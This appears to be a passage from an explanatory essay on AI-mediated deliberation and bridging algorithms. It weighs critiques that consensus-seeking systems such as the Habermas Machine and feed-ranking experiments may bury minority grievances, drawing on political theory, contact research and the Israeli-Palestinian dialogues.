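Some critics think better statements would not solve the main problem. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects to calling the Habermas Machine's procedure deliberation, because the participants never talk to one another. He thinks people often come to understand what others care about through friction. Sætra points out that Tessler and colleagues measured agreement but not whether participants gained respect or empathy for their opponents. The machine may just have produced wording that hid the conflict.

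Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, similarly criticizes the values built into the design, arguing that the design overemphasizes agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions.

This matters for dissenters because arguing is their main way of changing minds. Suppose the person who objects to votes at 16 is a teacher who has run mock elections for years. In a meeting, the others could ask what happened in those elections. In the Habermas Machine, the teacher can describe them in a critique, but the critique goes only to the model, so the other four learn about the elections only if the model includes them in the revised statement.

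The developers replied to this kind of criticism in an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025). They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement can therefore include the group's remaining disagreements as well as its points of agreement. They see the statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding decisions.

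The developers also defend keeping the process private, since people may be more honest when nobody else in the group can judge them. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, most participants felt that they had influenced the result, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The developers accept that people lose some of the trust and empathy that can develop face to face, but they consider it an open question whether a good proposal needs that trust and empathy.

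Privacy probably helps a dissenter who is afraid to speak up and hurts one who is good at persuading people. A system could serve both by collecting opinions privately, then letting the group discuss the draft before the final vote. It could also show everyone the anonymous critiques, so that the group would see an objection even if the model left it out of the statement.

The developers' plan for larger groups could make it easier to leave out dissenters. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. If 100 people share an objection but each sits at a different table, every table might leave the objection out of its statement, and it would never reach the next stage. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, those ten tables' statements would include it.

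The developers point out that participants could inspect the statements at every stage, so they could at least see where their view had been left out. They also suggest changing the voting rule to give minorities more influence, and letting people see and correct the rankings that the model predicts for them. If the model wrongly predicted that the teacher would support a statement, the teacher could then correct the prediction before the system chose a statement for the group.

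## Whether agreement serves the comfort of dominant groups

A group that counts as a side can block statements it dislikes, but it can't make the other side accept its complaints. Suppose a hospital consults its doctors and its cleaners, treating each occupation as a side. The cleaners earn so little that many live two hours away.

| Statement | Approval, doctors | Approval, cleaners | Minimum rule | Product rule |
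|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone here cares about the patients | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The hospital underpays its cleaners | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Cleaners should get a raise, paid for out of doctors' bonuses | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both rules treat the sides alike, so a complaint by the doctors about the cleaners would score just as badly. But the doctors have less to complain about. If the managers act only on the top statement, pay stays the same, which suits the doctors and leaves the cleaners without a raise. Critics therefore say that agreement serves the comfort of dominant groups. The stronger side loses little when people talk only about common ground, but the weaker side needs them to hear its grievance.

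The minimum rule differs most from a plain average when the weaker side has more members. If the hospital has nine cleaners for every doctor, the raise scores about 0.87 when averaged over all staff, but still 0.10 under the minimum rule. Giving a small side equal weight protects a privileged minority as well as a vulnerable one. During the negotiations that ended apartheid, South Africa's governing National Party wanted a veto for the white minority, and the African National Congress refused.

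Advantaged and disadvantaged groups may also differ in whether they want to talk about inequality. *Cross-group friendship and collective action in community solidarity initiatives with displaced people* cites research in which members of advantaged groups preferred not to discuss differences in status and power, while members of disadvantaged groups preferred to share their experiences of inequality.

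### Four objections from political theory

Long before software ranked people's statements, political theorists criticised the search for agreement between unequal groups, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Communication and the Other* (1996) that formal deliberation favours calm, assertive speech, which comes more easily to educated and powerful people. Appealing to the common good can make this worse, because people with less power are asked to set aside their own experience while the powerful define what is common. Young wanted deliberation to include storytelling and rhetoric as well as argument. In *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), she imagines a debate with an activist who would rather picket a meeting than join it, because the agenda already leaves out the alternatives that matter. She thought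 a democracy needed both deliberation and this kind of protest.

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders worries about who gets heard. She draws on research about American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to speak more and were more likely to lead. A jury can thus reach agreement through some members deferring to others. Sanders's alternative is testimony, in which people describe their own perspectives without having to find common ground.

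Nancy Fraser argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that groups with less power need their own places to talk, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". Her example is the American feminist movement, with its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women there developed terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences the wider public had no name for. A consultation in 1960 could not have found agreement about sexual harassment, because hardly anyone could have written a statement about it for others to agree with.

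Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, is the best-known defender of agonism, the view that democracy benefits from open conflict between opponents and should not try to eliminate it. She argues that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects the balance of power at the time. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries, who accept each other's right to fight for their ideas, rather than as enemies to destroy. She thinks that when the main parties stop offering real alternatives, people become apathetic or turn to movements that do treat opponents as enemies.

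These arguments lead to different advice for the hospital. Young would let a cleaner tell the story of the commute as well as state a position on pay. Sanders would publish that story whether or not the doctors approved of it. Fraser would want the cleaners to meet by themselves first. Mouffe would want an open contest over pay and would not expect it to end in agreement. Only Mouffe's objection would still apply if the doctors and cleaners were equally powerful.

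### When unequal groups discuss what they have in common

Psychologists have tested part of this argument. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) assigned students to a stronger or a weaker group and let the stronger group divide course credits between the two. First, members of both groups met, with instructions to discuss either what the groups had in common or how they differed.

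After talking about what they had in common, members of the weaker group were more likely to expect a fair share of the credits. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, these students had come to like the other group more and paid less attention to the inequality between them. Their trust was misplaced, because the stronger group favoured itself whatever the two groups had discussed.

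This supports the critics, but the weaker group didn't get a fair share after talking about differences either. The friendly conversation led people to expect a fair share they didn't get. In real life that expectation might stop them from organising, but the experiment ended when the stronger group handed out the credits, so it couldn't show what the weaker group would have done next.

Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer towards Arabs, and people who saw Jews as fairer were less likely to support social change. The survey can't establish whether the friendships or the attitudes came first. People who care less about changing the social order may find it easier to make Jewish friends.

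The researchers did not recommend avoiding common ground. They suggested meetings that cover both what the groups share and the injustice between them.

### Does contact reduce support for change?

Much of the later research concerns contact in general, such as friendships between members of different groups, rather than particular topics of conversation. One influential earlier study was *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, a telephone survey of 1,917 black and white South Africans led by the psychologist John Dixon. Interracial contact was associated with more support for policies to correct racial injustice among white respondents and less support among black respondents.

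Later work by Dixon and others suggests a reason. People who are treated well by members of the stronger group may conclude that they face little discrimination themselves, and then that their group faces little too. *The Socialization of Perceived Discrimination in Ethnic Minority Groups* describes this reasoning. Someone who sees less discrimination has less reason to join a protest against it.

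*Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* combined 98 studies, with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. It found that, on average, more contact with other groups went with slightly less support for change.

| Outcome among disadvantaged groups | Average correlation with contact |
|---|---|
| Seeing injustice | -0.07 |
| Collective action | -0.06 |
| Support for policies to repair injustice | -0.07 |

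If contact and support for such policies both follow a bell curve, a correlation of -0.07 means that about 48 per cent of people with above-average contact show above-average support, compared with 52 per cent of people with below-average contact. Between a quarter and just over a third of the studies, depending on the outcome measured, found the opposite relationship.

The small correlation may not come from friendly contact. People with many friends in the stronger group may have fewer bad experiences with it, which would give them less reason to protest. Once the meta-analysis took negative contact into account, positive contact was no longer related to the three outcomes.

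*A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support* (2020) found that disadvantaged people with more contact were generally less supportive of change, but the size and sometimes the direction of the relationship depended on how the researchers measured contact and support. For example, in both advantaged and disadvantaged groups, people with more contact were more willing to work in solidarity with the other group.

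The stronger side's words may matter most. Shum et al. (2025) review experiments in which a member of the advantaged group openly condemned the inequality during a friendly meeting. In one study, contact then no longer made the weaker side less willing to act, and in two others it made them more willing. In the hospital, the cleaners might therefore respond very differently to "The hospital underpays its cleaners" if a doctor said it than if only they did.

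### From conversation to ranked text

None of these studies tested a system optimized for agreement, so their findings apply only partly to such systems. If contact reduces support for change mainly because individuals are kind, ranked text should have a much weaker effect, because reading a post at the top of a feed doesn't involve being treated well or badly, as dealing with a friend or colleague does.

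But in their first experiment, Saguy and colleagues changed the topic of conversation, which is close to what a ranking does. A consultation that lists only the statements both sides approve of also turns attention towards what they share. If the weaker group stops thinking about the inequality because nobody mentions it, text might have the same effect as talk. The effect of text might even be stronger, because the laboratory conversation happened once, whereas people check a feed every day.

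A feed could also make it harder for the weaker group to talk among themselves, which they can still do after a friendly meeting. A platform that applies bridging to every post could rank a group's own appeals lower because the other side wouldn't approve of them, even when only the group's members are reading. Cleaners who follow only other cleaners might see fewer posts about a pay dispute. This would damage the separate spaces that Fraser thought weaker groups need.

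Researchers could test this by repeating the course-credit experiment in writing. Members of both groups would submit statements, and the weaker group would then read them ranked by approval on both sides, ranked by a plain average, or in random order. Members of the weaker group could then say how many credits they expected and, after seeing the result, decide whether to sign a complaint. The complaint would measure willingness to act, which the original experiment did not measure.

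### What Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed on

The Remesh dialogues between Israelis and Palestinians are a harder test because the groups were unequal in power and Israel's war in Gaza was going on. They took place between April and July 2024, after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The organisers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations.

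Konya and colleagues took the power imbalance into account. Each of the three sides held its own dialogue before any joint one, and the Israeli Jews went first because they belonged to the more powerful group. Before hearing anything from the Palestinians, they had to say which lines they would not cross. Their list included harming Palestinian civilians, depriving Palestinians of human rights, and talk of deporting them.

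Israeli participants said they would not accept any justification of the October attack. During a review of the results, some people worried that a rule against justifying the attack would also forbid explaining why it had happened. The reviewers agreed that people could discuss the attack's causes but could not claim it was morally right. Without this distinction, a rule that sounded reasonable to one side might have kept the other from talking about decades of conflict.

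About 120 people then took part in the joint dialogue, which produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Participants approved or rejected each statement and ranked the demands and the messages separately. The ranks below give the three sides equal weight.

| Statement | Lowest approval on any side | Rank in its list |
|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | |
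| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| International fund to prepare a long-term solution | 93% | 3 |
| Include civil society in peace talks | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| **To people in the region** | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
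| Press governments to stop fighting and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The demand to end the occupation is good evidence against the charge that agreement always suits the stronger group. At least 84 per cent of the Israeli Jews who voted endorsed it, even though it names a central Palestinian grievance and asks Israel to give something up. The participants also agreed on plainer language than the researchers used, since Konya and colleagues avoided the word "occupation" in their own description of the conflict to stay neutral.

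A stricter target could remove the same demand. It had the lowest score of the ten under the minimum rule, and a threshold of 90 per cent would have excluded only that demand. Yet participants ranked it second in its list. The statement about self-determination had the highest score but came fourth, although the rankings in that list were close. Approval rates do not measure how much a statement matters to people.

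World leaders didn't receive the demand either. The organisers' joint letter to governments included the five demands from the first list but didn't mention the occupation.

Some of the statements also commit people to more than others. Observers could check whether a ceasefire had begun and the hostages had come home. The statement on ending the occupation has a definite aim, but it gives no date and doesn't say what would happen to people living in the settlements. None of the ten says where a border should run, who should govern Jerusalem or whether refugees could return.

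Some of the apparent agreement in the earlier dialogues was even weaker. Konya and colleagues placed a Palestinian objection to "supporting the war on Gaza" beside the Israeli participants' rule against harming Palestinian civilians, but cautioned that the two were not equivalent. Someone could accept the Israeli rule and still support the war if they believed the army was trying to spare civilians.

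*Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an article written by an advocate of bridging for the International Catalan Institute for Peace (ICIP), acknowledges that several of the shared values and visions from the dialogues were vague. It compares them to diplomatic agreements in which negotiators who can't agree on how to divide something may agree to divide it "fairly" so that talks can continue. The dispute returns later, and the stronger party can usually wait longer for it to be settled.

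### The objection to normalization

Many Palestinians object to joint projects with Israelis as "normalization", because such projects can make an unequal relationship look like an ordinary one between equals. The Palestinian campaign for an academic and cultural boycott of Israel accepts a joint project only if the Israeli participants publicly recognise Palestinian rights, including the right of refugees to return, and the project resists the occupation rather than merely promoting coexistence.

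The peacebuilders' statements would meet only some of the boycott's conditions. They include a demand to end the occupation, but nothing about refugees or equal rights for Palestinian citizens of Israel. Someone who accepts those conditions could reasonably say that the dialogue made relations look harmonious before the stronger side had accepted its obligations.

That person would probably not have taken part, and people who stay away don't lower any side's approval rate. All the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered. Konya and colleagues say this group doesn't represent Israelis and Palestinians in general, and they suggest asking a representative sample to vote on the final statements. This would bring in more opponents, but a refusal to recognise the process at all would still look like a missing answer.

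The objection also has a drawback, because a Palestinian organiser who refuses every joint project gives up the chance to win support from Israelis who oppose the occupation. The research on friendly contact suggests a compromise in which the stronger side condemns the injustice before anyone looks for common ground. The dialogues came close to this order when the Israeli participants committed themselves first.

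### Making conflict constructive

Defenders of bridging answer that they don't want to end conflict. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) say the aim is "to transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", and they cite agonistic theory in support. Mouffe, an agonistic theorist, also wants opponents not to treat each other as enemies, so a feed with fewer threats and the same number of arguments would suit her too.

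The idea comes from conflict transformation, a school of peacebuilding associated with the American mediator John Paul Lederach. Its practitioners try to change the relationships and institutions behind a dispute as well as settle it. Lederach drew on the British peace researcher Adam Curle, who thought unequal conflicts usually need to go through stages. The weaker group first becomes aware of the injustice, then confronts the stronger one until the balance of power shifts, and only then can the two negotiate properly. On this view, a consensus target that rewards agreement too early could hold back the confrontation that makes a fair agreement possible.

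The strongest part of the defence is that hostility usually hurts minorities more than majorities. Suppose a forum has 900 members from a majority and 100 from a minority, and 5 per cent of each group send one insult to somebody in the other. The majority send 45 insults, or 0.45 for each member of the minority, while the minority send 5, or about 0.006 for each member of the majority. On average, a member of the minority receives 81 times as many insults, even though both groups send them at the same rate.

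A platform could therefore help a minority by reducing insults, but only if it can tell an insult from an angry complaint. Stray and colleagues tested one algorithm that tries to do this by scoring posts with text classifiers. A personal story adds 1/6 to the score, while moral outrage subtracts 1/18 and an insult subtracts 1/8.

Suppose a tenant describes how a landlord turned her away because of her ethnicity, and the classifiers fully detect both the story and her anger. Her post scores about 0.11. If she also insults the landlord, the score falls to about -0.01. An angry call to picket the landlord's office, with no personal story, scores about -0.06. This ranking would promote the kind of testimony Sanders wanted people to hear but demote the call for action that might follow.

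### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

This algorithm was one of five in the largest experiment on the question. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and had them install a browser extension that could change their feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. Each person got either an unchanged feed or one changed by one of the five algorithms.

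One of them, "diverse approval", is a consensus target. It worked on the feeds of 1,433 people:

1. A classifier picked out the posts about politics or social issues in a person's feed.
2. The extension replaced them with other posts on such issues, mostly from news outlets with little slant, civil society organisations and elected politicians.
3. To qualify, a replacement had to score at least 3 out of 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Democrat would find it, and the same for the average Republican. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave both scores.
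4. If political and social posts made up less than 15 per cent of the feed, the extension added more.

The last step prevented the algorithm from replacing political posts with recipes. But a language model predicted the approval, and the researchers did not systematically check its predictions against people's opinions. The design also narrowed the range of voices, since a friend's post about a local protest would count as political and could be replaced by a governor's. From mid-November, the researchers excluded city and state issues from the replacements.

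The main outcome was affective polarization, which combines people's dislike of the other party with their warmth towards their own. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Negative numbers mean less polarization.

| Algorithm | Effect on polarization | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse approval | -0.011 | -0.046 to 0.024 |
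| Classifiers for constructive and hostile language | -0.042 | -0.075 to -0.009 |
| Added news from reliable sources | -0.044 | -0.077 to -0.011 |
| All five algorithms together | -0.027 | -0.051 to -0.003 |

Diverse approval had an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and it reduced the time people spent on X by about half a minute a day. The clearest reductions in polarization came from algorithms that did not seek approval from both sides. This is weak support for the defence of consensus targets in particular, although the interval for diverse approval also includes a reduction as large as either of the two best estimates.

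Even the overall effect was small. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that estimate on its own was not statistically significant at the usual level. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and journalists would then adapt what they post. They also could not alter feeds on phones.

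The experiment did not test whether less hostility means less protest, because it did not measure voting, donations, petitions or willingness to demonstrate. The closest question, shown in some feeds before the election, asked how interested people had been in the campaign. The algorithms had no detectable effect on the answers, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a meaningful one.

One result resembles what worried Saguy and colleagues. Across the five algorithms, general trust in other people rose by 0.11 standard deviations among participants who were not white, but by only 0.04 among white participants, which was not statistically significant. The increase could have benefited people who had feared others too much, or it could mean that some people expected fairer treatment than they were going to get. Stray and colleagues did not measure anything that could distinguish these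 possibilities, and the comparison is one of many in the study, so the difference may be due to chance.

A follow-up could ask members of disadvantaged groups whether they still noticed discrimination, then give them a real petition to sign. If optimizing for approval across political divides reduced insults without reducing signatures, the case for it would be much stronger.

### Friction and organised opposition

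Some recent critics think that even a successful experiment would miss the point. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Wichers starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality can conflict in ways that listening won't resolve. Democracy deals with this by letting the losers keep their rights and try again. An opposition party can campaign to reverse a law, but the losing side of an algorithm "has no standing", because nobody can vote out an objective written into code.

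Her positive example is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party that used a chatbot during the 2026 election to explain its proposals and collect reactions. Voters asked more than 38,000 questions and made over 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but a sizeable minority of voters worried about the public services the tax paid for. Team Mirai chose to compete by representing this minority, whose doubts a search for the most widely acceptable position might have smoothed over. The party won 11 seats with almost 7 per cent of the vote.

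Wichers calls the problem with optimising for consensus "categorical", meaning that no better scoring rule could fix it. That seems too strong, because she accepts vTaiwan, which also looked for statements with support in both groups. She accepts it because it left the final decision to politicians. Her argument is more convincing against treating a system's result as the decision than against using that result to inform the decision. She adds that Team Mirai's own chatbot had a list of blocked terms, so a tool can limit the political conversation without aiming for agreement.

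Other critics put more weight on organisations. A consultation asks individuals for their opinions over an hour or a week, whereas unions, parties and churches keep people together for years. Their members learn to bargain, and a group that loses one dispute has a reason to stay for the next. When the United States redesigned its algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, patients and donors' families argued with doctors and scientists for about ten years. Nobody got everything they wanted, but most could accept the result. An AI could have written a compromise in minutes, but the patients would not have had those years to become a group the doctors had to negotiate with.

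Organised groups also bridge divides. ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, includes Muslim centres, churches, child-care workers and white working-class people from rural areas. It helped to win a large expansion of the state's social programmes in 2023, when the Democrats had a majority of one in the state Senate. The coalition crossed divides of race, religion and region, but the programme could still have scored badly on a target based on agreement between the two parties.

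A consensus target could be useful inside such a coalition, where the members are less unequal. *Fostering Solidarity Among Ethnic Minority Groups* starts from the expectation that friendly contact between minorities makes them more willing to support one another, because people who have faced similar discrimination are more likely to talk about it. The hospital's cleaners could rank their demands by approval among both day and night staff, or both permanent and agency workers. They could then take the winning demand to the managers as a union, whether or not the doctors liked it.
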